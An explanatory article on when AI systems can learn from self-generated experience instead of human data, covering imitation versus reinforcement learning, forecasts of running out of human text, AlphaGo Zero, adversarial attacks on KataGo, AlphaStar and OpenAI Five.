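# When Learning from Self-Generated Experience Stops Needing Human Data

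## What human data supplies and what self-generated experience can supply

A machine-learning system can learn from human data or from self-generated experience. Human data is anything people produced that a model learns from: text, recorded games, proofs, problem statements, ratings of a model's answers. Self-generated experience is the system's own attempts and what the environment returned, such as the result of a game or an error message. Most current systems use both. The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict a very large body of mostly human text, then practise on tasks that are scored. A few systems have learned from practice alone, among them AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to learn Go from only the rules. Others fail without human examples, either because their attempts never succeed or because what they learn is of no use to people. Whether a system can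 do without human data depends on the task and on what the human data contributed.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show two ways of learning in full. A program that plays it needs a policy, a rule for choosing its next action. Here the policy can be a table that lists, for every position, the probability of playing in each empty square.

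In imitation learning, the program fills that table from demonstrations, which are records of people doing the task. Suppose the records include 100 games in which the first player opened in the centre, and the second player replied in a corner in 70 of them and in the middle of an edge in the other 30. Training matches the program's choices to the people's, so it plays the corner with probability 0.7 and the edge with probability 0.3. The edge reply loses, because the first player can take a corner beside it, which forces the second player to block the diagonal, and then make two threats at once with the next move. The program makes this mistake as often as people did because plain imitation ignores who won.

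Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions leading to higher reward more likely, the reward being a number that training tries to raise. For noughts and crosses the number might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program starts by moving at random, plays each game to the end, and then adjusts every move it made according to the result. In their simplest forms the two methods change the policy by almost the same rule:

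Imitation: Δθ = α ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the move a person made

RL: Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the move the program made

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to move a in position s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that move more likely, α is a small step size, and R is the reward. Imitation gives every human move the same weight, while RL makes the program's own moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. People still contribute to RL, but they do so by defining the reward R rather than by choosing the move a.

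One game is weak evidence, because a lost game may contain several good moves that the update wrongly discourages, but these errors average out over thousands of games. What the program learns also depends on its opponent. An opponent who moves at random often fails to punish the edge reply, so the move looks sound. In self-play, the opponent (or the setter of the system's tasks) is a copy or partner of the system, so it improves along with the learner. Once the copy that moves first has found the double threat, the average result of the edge reply falls towards −1, while that of the corner reply settles near 0, the value of the draw that correct play gives. The program then stops playing the edge reply without any human instruction.

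Learning from self-generated experience depends on early attempts earning reward often enough to learn from. In noughts and crosses, two players moving at random produce a winner in about 87% of games, so a program can start learning from the first few. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce working software, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

### The loop of self-generated experience

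The same cycle appears in larger systems. A language model learning to program might be asked to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. It makes, say, sixteen attempts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A test suite scores each attempt by running it on lists whose answers are already known. If three pass, the policy update makes the word choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other thirteen less likely. The model then moves on to a harder task.

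Many RL methods for language models compare each attempt at a task with the average of a group of attempts. If all the attempts pass or all fail, none differs from the average and the update is zero. The model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes solves, and it needs harder ones as it improves. In a board game, the improving opponent provides the added difficulty. In mathematics or code, a person or a second model has to write the harder problems. Some systems split self-play into a proposer, which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them.

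The scoring step needs a verifier, a procedure outside the model that decides whether an answer is right, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker or a test suite. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call other evaluators judges, such as a language model prompted to grade essays. A test suite is a borderline case by that standard, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

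Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and ranked sources of feedback, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observed that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked feedback, and that training on self-generated material works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but degrades elsewhere. Because this literature is very young (74% of the papers date from 2026), it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the checkers and how much from researchers choosing to work where checkers exist.

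### Five things that human data supplies

Human data serves at least five purposes in training, and a learner that doesn't need it for one may still need it for another.

Human data most visibly supplies starting behaviour, a policy good enough to earn some reward. Random moves are enough in noughts and crosses. Language models get their starting behaviour from pretraining, the first training stage, in which they learn to predict a large body of mostly human text. After pretraining, a model can already write programs that sometimes run, so it has some successes to build on when it practises.

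People also supply tasks. A board game needs only one, the game itself, but mathematics and programming need a stream of problems for the model to attempt. These problems can be a tiny fraction of the text used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model to reason at length before answering. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this stage of training used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them. A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate implies roughly 100,000 generated tokens for every human one.

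Learning also requires a way to check results. People can rate answers or write an answer key, and an automatic verifier can replace them wherever correctness has a mechanical test. A program can detect three marks in a row in tic-tac-toe, for example, but judging a condolence letter requires a human reader.

Conventions are habits that work only because others share them, such as a word's meaning or a signal between partners. Noughts and crosses has none, which is one reason it is easy to learn alone. A car that learned to drive in a simulator with copies of itself could settle on the left or right side of the road, and either would work as long as it drove only among those copies. It could not learn from this practice which side a particular country uses, so it would need information about that country.

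Human data also conveys which results are worth having. In a game, the rules define both the aim and how to check whether it has been met. In ordinary work these are separate matters. Tests can show that a program meets its specification, but not whether anyone should want the program. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction when they discuss why people still set the direction of AI research. Part of the difficulty is verifying results, but someone must first choose what deserves evaluation. Their classification of self-improving systems deliberately takes the objective as given, and so does nearly every training method called self-improvement.

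Rules, simulators and reward functions are also human input, but they differ from data. A few sentences of rules define all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, and no one has to write more rules as the learner improves. Demonstrations and problem sets, by contrast, tend to run short just when a learner needs better ones. Rules and rewards also set the learner's aims. If the programmer reverses the signs of the reward, the same learner with the same experience becomes very good at losing.

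### Three meanings of "no human data"

Researchers and journalists use the phrase to make at least three different claims. One is that the learner saw no demonstrations and so found its own way of doing the task. Another is that people wrote none of its tasks. The broadest, for a language model, is that no stage of its training, including pretraining, used human text.

These claims are largely independent. A noughts-and-crosses program that learns from recorded games uses no human text but depends entirely on demonstrations. A language model can practise on human-written problems without seeing any worked solutions during that practice, though it saw many in pretraining. The label "zero-data" causes the most confusion because it describes only the practice stage. Chen and colleagues define zero-data self-play as starting "from nothing but a base model", and a base model has already been pretrained.

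| Learner | Demonstrations | Human-written tasks | Human text at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, from recorded games | Yes | Only the game itself | No |
| Noughts and crosses, by self-play | No | Only the game itself | No |
| Language model practising on human-written problems | None needed in practice; many in pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Language model in "zero-data" self-play | None in practice; many in pretraining | None in practice; many in pretraining | Yes |

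### How much human text is left

The question has become pressing because developers have been using human text much faster than people write it. Epoch AI finds that the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. The supply of text grows far more slowly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive from which most developers draw, holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. That is growth of 12 to 20% a year. The archive probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens, many of them duplicates or junk. Libraries hold too little text to close the gap. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) documents the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's collections, which total 242 billion tokens, less than a quarter of one per cent of the web archive.

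*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much public human text is good enough for training, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. They changed that date to 2028 after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm.

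The date also depends on how much text developers choose to train each model on. They often train a smaller model on more text than would make the most efficient use of their computing power, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times the efficient amount would use up the stock of text by 2027, and that using a hundred times the amount would use it up by 2025.

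Epoch AI's later figures, in *AI in 2030*, move the forecast range earlier. They still put the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, but general-purpose public text is now forecast to plausibly run out before 2027, and on current trends a single leading training run could use the entire stock before 2030. The large uncertainty about the stock has little effect on these dates because training sets grow so quickly. A training set of 30 trillion tokens that grows 2.7-fold a year passes 300 trillion in about 2.3 years, so a tenfold error in the size of the stock shifts the date by only about 2.3 years.

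As of December 2026, the early end of that forecast has arrived, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it came true because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). The report, an annual survey of the field, still cites the older range of 2026 to 2032, but notes that some leading researchers believe the good text has already been used up. In November, a 12-person expert panel that Stanford convenes every five years reached a similar view. It found that the method behind the main advances of the past five years, using more computing power and more data, is running short of new, high-quality data (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

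Human data also runs short earlier in some places than in others. In August, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of the world's web content. The Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets. Human contributions to the web are also becoming harder to identify. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite which found that AI wrote slightly over half of newly published online content from January 2025.

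AI progress need not stop when the supply of human text runs out. On Epoch AI's assumptions, images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, although it is uncertain how much a model would learn from them. Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model or program, could be larger still. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day, or tens of trillions a year. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton expect learning from self-generated experience to overtake learning from human records, and call the coming period the "era of experience".

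Stanford HAI finds growing evidence that synthetic data improves models in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including through RL. It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up pretraining five- to tenfold, but the finished models are no better than those trained on real text. Large models trained only on synthetic text still trail the leading models, and replacing real text altogether risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on their own or each other's output. General-purpose language models therefore still get their starting behaviour largely from people.

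The kind of human data developers want is changing. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable, because a developer can turn each one into a large amount of practice. A model can keep learning from a good problem for as long as further attempts are useful, whereas the value of a page of human writing used to be roughly what a model could learn by predicting it.

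## Go: learning from the rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10^172 positions, far too many for the kind of stored table of moves that a program can use for noughts and crosses. A Go program instead needs a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that can give sensible outputs for positions that were not in its training data. DeepMind built Go programs first with human games and then without them, so Go is an unusually good test of what the human games contributed.

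### AlphaGo's use of human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, which used two networks. A policy network gave a probability for each possible next move, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved through reinforcement learning from self-play. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself.

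To choose a move, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and replies. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. Silver and colleagues noted that people had expected this to take at least another decade.

In March 2016 an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). AlphaGo had gone beyond what it first learned from human games, but the match could not show whether it had needed those games to play this well.

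### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value v runs from −1 (the player to move looks certain to lose) to +1 (that player looks certain to win). At first θ is random, so both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps.

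1. **Search.** The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every step it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far after that move and U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has seldom tried:

   U(s, a) = k P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

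P(s, a) is the network's probability for move a, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, and k is a constant. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the resulting v to the averages of the moves that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
2. **Play.** The program turns the counts into search probabilities π, so that a move with half the visits gets a probability of one half, and picks a move at random according to π. After the first 30 moves, it plays the most-visited move.
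3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a label z, +1 if the player to move there won and −1 if that player lost.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The new network replaces the current one in self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

Search improves on the network's suggestions by checking where they lead. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%. The search tries it a few times, finds that it leads to good positions, and keeps returning to it until the move has 800 of the 1,600 visits. Its search probability is then 50%, and training moves the network's estimate towards 50%. The next search starts from better suggestions and wastes fewer simulations on bad moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small,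 so the program becomes strong by repeating the process many times.

A random network gives the search almost no useful guidance. The first useful information comes from finished games, which the rules can score. The value output learns which nearly finished positions tend to lead to wins, and the search begins to favour moves that lead to those positions. The network's judgement improves first near the end of the game, then in earlier positions, and eventually in the opening.

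Training reduces a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave v = 0.4, the error is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96 if the player lost and 0.36 if the player won. The second term is the cross-entropy, −Σ π_a log p_a summed over all moves, which is smallest when p matches π. The move in the example contributes −0.5 × log 0.05, or about 1.5, which would fall to 0.35 if the network's probability for that move rose to 50%. The last term is a light penalty on large values of θ (c is 0.0001), which discourages the network from memorising quirks of particular games.

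The cross-entropy term is imitation learning. It uses the same rule that copies human moves in noughts and crosses, but here the policy learns to copy the program's own search. Human demonstrations can be replaced in this way only if some procedure can turn a policy into a better one, as search does in Go.

### What the human games were worth

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

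| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, without search | No | 3,055 |

A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's rating drops by more than 2,000 points without search, so the network had learned only part of what the search could find.

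AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The result suggests that starting from human games gave no lasting advantage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those games, because Master also used hand-designed inputs.

Silver and colleagues made a tighter comparison by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. They used the same form of loss, with the human's move in place of π. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the imitator predicted 54.3% of moves and the self-taught network 49.0%. The imitator also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of those professional games more accurately,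 with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. After the first day, knowing what wins mattered more to playing strength than predicting what people would play.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. But it learned ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, even though human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

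People still provided the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Until then, the best chess programs had relied on years of tuning by experts. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game and reached superhuman strength in all three.

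AlphaZero's search needs those rules to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, learned a model to use in their place. Its network turns the position into an internal summary, then predicts the likely reward and how each move would change that summary. The search uses these predictions, so the same program could learn Atari video games as well as board games. MuZero still needed a real game to practise in, because it could improve its predictions only by comparing them with what happened.

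### Why self-play is enough in Go

Go can be simulated exactly with very little computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero examined roughly 1.6 trillion positions in its first run. At 0.4 seconds a move, playing those games one at a time would have taken about 12 years.

The result of each game is also unambiguous. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, but a program in training cannot rely on agreement, so DeepMind used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score any final board mechanically. White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws. Even two random players therefore always produce a winner, so training has a reward signal from the first game.

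Self-play also keeps the opponent at the learner's level. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little from the score.

Finally, Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such a game, the rules alone determine what it means to play well, so the learner needs no information about how people behave. Games with more players, or with shared interests, lack this property.

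### The minimax guarantee

Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1, 0 or −1 like noughts and crosses, shows why. A player who picks each option with probability one third averages exactly 0 against every possible opponent. Nobody can guarantee more than that, because the opponent can use the same strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind:

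max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

Here u(x, y) is the first player's average score when the players use strategies x and y. The left side is the highest average score the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the first player's strategy. The right side is the lowest average score the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two sides are equal, each player has a minimax strategy that secures this shared amount, called the value of the game, whatever the other does. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

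The guarantee also covers games with hidden information. Stratego players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces, so they must bluff. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos learned from 163 million games of self-play, then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws.

The theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but not that training will find it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts by favouring rock, practises against a copy of itself and always switches to the best reply can cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever. An older method, fictitious play, avoids this by replying to the average of all the opponent's past choices, and those averages approach one third for each move. Practical self-play with a neural network has no such proof of convergence.

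A trained network is also an approximation, and small errors can lead to heavy losses. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, breaks even against a random opponent. Against one who always plays paper, they lose half the games and win a quarter, for an average of −0.25. The gap between this worst case and the value of the game is the player's exploitability. Nobody can calculate exploitability in Go, because that would require finding the best possible opponent. Elo ratings do not measure it, since they average over whichever opponents happened to play.

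### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with some extra help such as a hand-designed input that marks ladders. The researchers rewarded the new network only for beating a frozen copy of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would have lost every game to the full program, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

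The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under Tromp–Taylor scoring. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given KataGo the win, so the result is weak evidence about Go skill. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained the attacker again.

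The second attack exposed a real error in KataGo's play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, explains that the attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which makes it far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

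The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in real games as skill rises. A strong Go player who helped develop the attack learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other players have used the method against several other self-taught programs.

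### Repairs, and the positions self-play misses

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions with rings in them. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move by using a slightly different ring.

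Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each. A new ring attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that had trained on many more such positions and ran 65,536 simulations a move. The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker learned to beat it again. The final attacker still won 42% of games at the same level of search. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The attacker won 78% of games against that version.

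Each repair worked against the attacks used in its training, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human would handle just as easily. In one unrelated attack, KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues found the weakness in two kinds of network, so they suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces only opponents with the same blind spots. If neither copy detects that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and their games never correct the mistake.

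Training on human games would not necessarily have prevented this weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and these were vulnerable too. On 24 recorded attack games, the attack's estimated probability of success was 70%. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers cut this to 24%. However, they did not train a new attacker against that network, and newly trained attackers had defeated the earlier repairs.

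In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes the weakness to a shortcut. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonal to it. This test fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in training, so the network applies the test that works everywhere else. People make the same mistake at first but usually correct it after a few examples, whereas the network needs examples of many configurations, which multiply with the size of the loop and the groups around it.

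Wu reports that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. KataGo's public training run added a new large model in April 2026, so the win rates against older versions may not apply to it. The hand-written positions are human data, but they are tasks rather than demonstrations. KataGo became superhuman without them, and needs them for situations that its own games almost never reach. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for StarCraft, would be a more automatic remedy.

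## StarCraft and Dota 2: when random play does not find the reward

A game of Go always produces a winner, even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. Someone pressing random buttons would be very unlikely to assemble an army and win with it. DeepMind therefore trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, on nearly a million recorded human games. At about the same time, OpenAI built a program for Dota 2, another complex battle game, without using any human demonstrations.

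### The arithmetic of exploration

Suppose a task pays a reward only after ten right choices in a row, each from eight options. A random player succeeds with probability (1/8)^10, so it needs 8^10 attempts on average, or about 1.07 billion. Another player has watched people do the task and makes each right choice half the time. This player needs 2^10 attempts, or 1,024. In general:

expected attempts = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

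Here pᵢ is the probability of making the right choice at step i. Researchers call a set of starting probabilities like these a prior. The second player still fails 99.9% of the time, but a computer can make a thousand attempts quickly, and reinforcement learning can build on the first success.

More computing power is a poor substitute for a prior, because each extra choice multiplies the number of attempts by eight. A thousand times more computing would let random play find sequences only about three choices longer. A prior can also fail because of a single choice. If it gives the right option even odds on nine choices but only 1 in 100,000 on the tenth, the average rises to 51 million attempts.

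Reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, can improve the odds without demonstrations. If every right choice earned a reward, the random player could learn one step at a time. It would need about eight attempts per step, or 80 in total, provided it never forgot a step it had learned. A curriculum that starts the player one choice from the goal, then two, then three, has much the same effect. Both methods need a designer who knows what progress looks like.

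### AlphaStar's use of human games

A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. For each action, the player decides what to do, which units should do it and where, so there are about 10^26 possible choices. When *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the game as a test for RL, standard methods could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

Exploration remains hard after the first win. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but at first the program would use them badly and lose, so training would discourage it from building them. It would discover their value only if it happened to build them and use them well over thousands of steps.

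AlphaStar used human games to get around this problem in three ways. Before any RL, its policy network learned to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.

RL training also penalized AlphaStar for moving away from the policy that imitated people, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. This KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from abandoning things that people often do, even if they were not yet helping it to win.

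The third use was a reward for following human strategies. DeepMind sampled a strategy from a replay and summarised it as the first 20 buildings and units the player made, plus a list of everything that appeared later. AlphaStar received this summary as an input and earned extra reward for matching it. If the summary included early aircraft, AlphaStar practised with aircraft, whether or not they were its best option at the time. It did not receive these summaries in its official games against people.

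### Strategy cycles and the league

StarCraft's strategies form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with three kinds of unit. Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays, Void Rays fly out of the Immortals' reach, and Immortals defeat Stalkers. A program that plays only its latest copy can forget how to beat a strategy once its opponent stops using it.

Fictitious play prevents much of this forgetting, but giving all past opponents equal time wastes games on those that the program always beats. AlphaStar instead chose its past opponents with a probability proportional to:

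(1 − w)^k

Here w is AlphaStar's chance of beating the opponent, and k controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose k is 2 and AlphaStar beats three past opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so 96% of these games are against the third opponent.

DeepMind also trained opponents to find weaknesses. Its league had three main agents, one for each StarCraft race (the sides a player can choose), and nine exploiters. Three exploiters trained against the current main agents, and the other six trained against every past player to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Like the network that defeated KataGo, an exploiter did not need to be good at the whole game. Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitating policy, so even new opponents drew on human games. By the end of training, the league contained almost 900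 saved players.

In short test runs, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play reached almost the same Elo as training against a mixture of current and past opponents, but the agent forgot more of how to beat earlier versions. Its average win rate against the past version that beat it most often was 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing past versions. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

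### What the replays were worth

After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official server. After 44 days in the league, it ranked above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster, the top level, with all three races. A professional player had approved the limits on its speed and its view of the map. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study its weaknesses the way people later studied KataGo's.

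DeepMind tested the effect of the human data by removing it one part at a time. The ratings below use a scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0, so they cannot be compared with the Go ratings.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
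| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategy statistics | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the "Very Easy" bot. RL without a penalty for departing from human play added only 84 points to a policy trained to imitate humans. Including the penalty added another 380, so most of the improvement from RL depended on using the human data throughout training.

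These runs were much smaller than the full one, using one map, one race and 10 billion steps. Each AlphaStar agent processed roughly 50,000 steps a second, so 10 billion steps is a little over two days of training, about a twentieth of the full run. Human data made an enormous difference at that scale, but the experiment does not show that an agent without it would have stayed at 149 for 44 days, or that it would have failed with a shaped reward or a curriculum. DeepMind's claim that there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge is stronger than this test can support.

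Teams with less computing power relied on human games at least as heavily. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce AlphaStar at Tencent with 288 graphics processors. Within five days, the agents in their league had settled into a narrow range of strategies. The researchers restored variety by training six specialist agents on six selected sets of human replays, and added some hand-written rules. Their main agent played three five-game matches, after about 8, 26 and 33 days of training, each against a different highly ranked player, and won 14 of the 15 games.

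The number of replays may matter less than their variety and quality. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) found that imitating 4,638 replays and imitating 105,034 led to about the same peak win rate against the "Elite" bot, slightly above 70%. The larger set helped only when they also processed more games in each training update. Choosing replays by stronger players raised the win rate to about 85%. After league training, their agent beat two top professionals 2–0 each and found strategies rare in human games. The agent learned its first strategies from human players, but their skill did not limit how well it could eventually play.

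### OpenAI Five and the designers' knowledge

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a typical 45-minute game. It learned from self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of them.

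*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team wrote a shaped reward at the start of the project, based on members' knowledge of the game. Each hero gained 5 points for a win and 0.6 for every 100 gold, and lost 1 for dying. Further rewards covered experience, health and enemy buildings. A hero could therefore learn from the next few seconds of play instead of waiting 45 minutes for the result.

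Programmers also wrote fixed rules for how OpenAI Five bought items and chose which abilities to improve. AlphaStar had learned similar decisions, such as which buildings to construct first, from replays. The only data OpenAI Five used from human games was a record of which items players usually buy, which the team used to vary purchases during training.

OpenAI also simplified the game by supporting only 17 of its 117 heroes. In a short test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower. This suggests that the limit was not essential, although the team did not test the larger set at championship level. Training lasted ten months, but the program and the game changed repeatedly. OpenAI later trained a new copy from scratch on the final version. This took two months, and the new copy beat the original in over 98% of games.

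The designers' knowledge partly took the place of the player data that AlphaStar used, but the agent could begin learning without the shaped reward. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI rewarded only winning and losing. The agent reached 155 on the TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. OpenAI's hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254, so this agent was much stronger than the bot but still well below the version that beat OG. It also learned much more slowly than with the shaped reward, and it still had the scripted purchases.

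The design of Dota 2 probably helped. Computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base throughout the game and attack whatever they meet, so a team can make progress towards winning even when its heroes do little. In StarCraft, players have no army until they build one.

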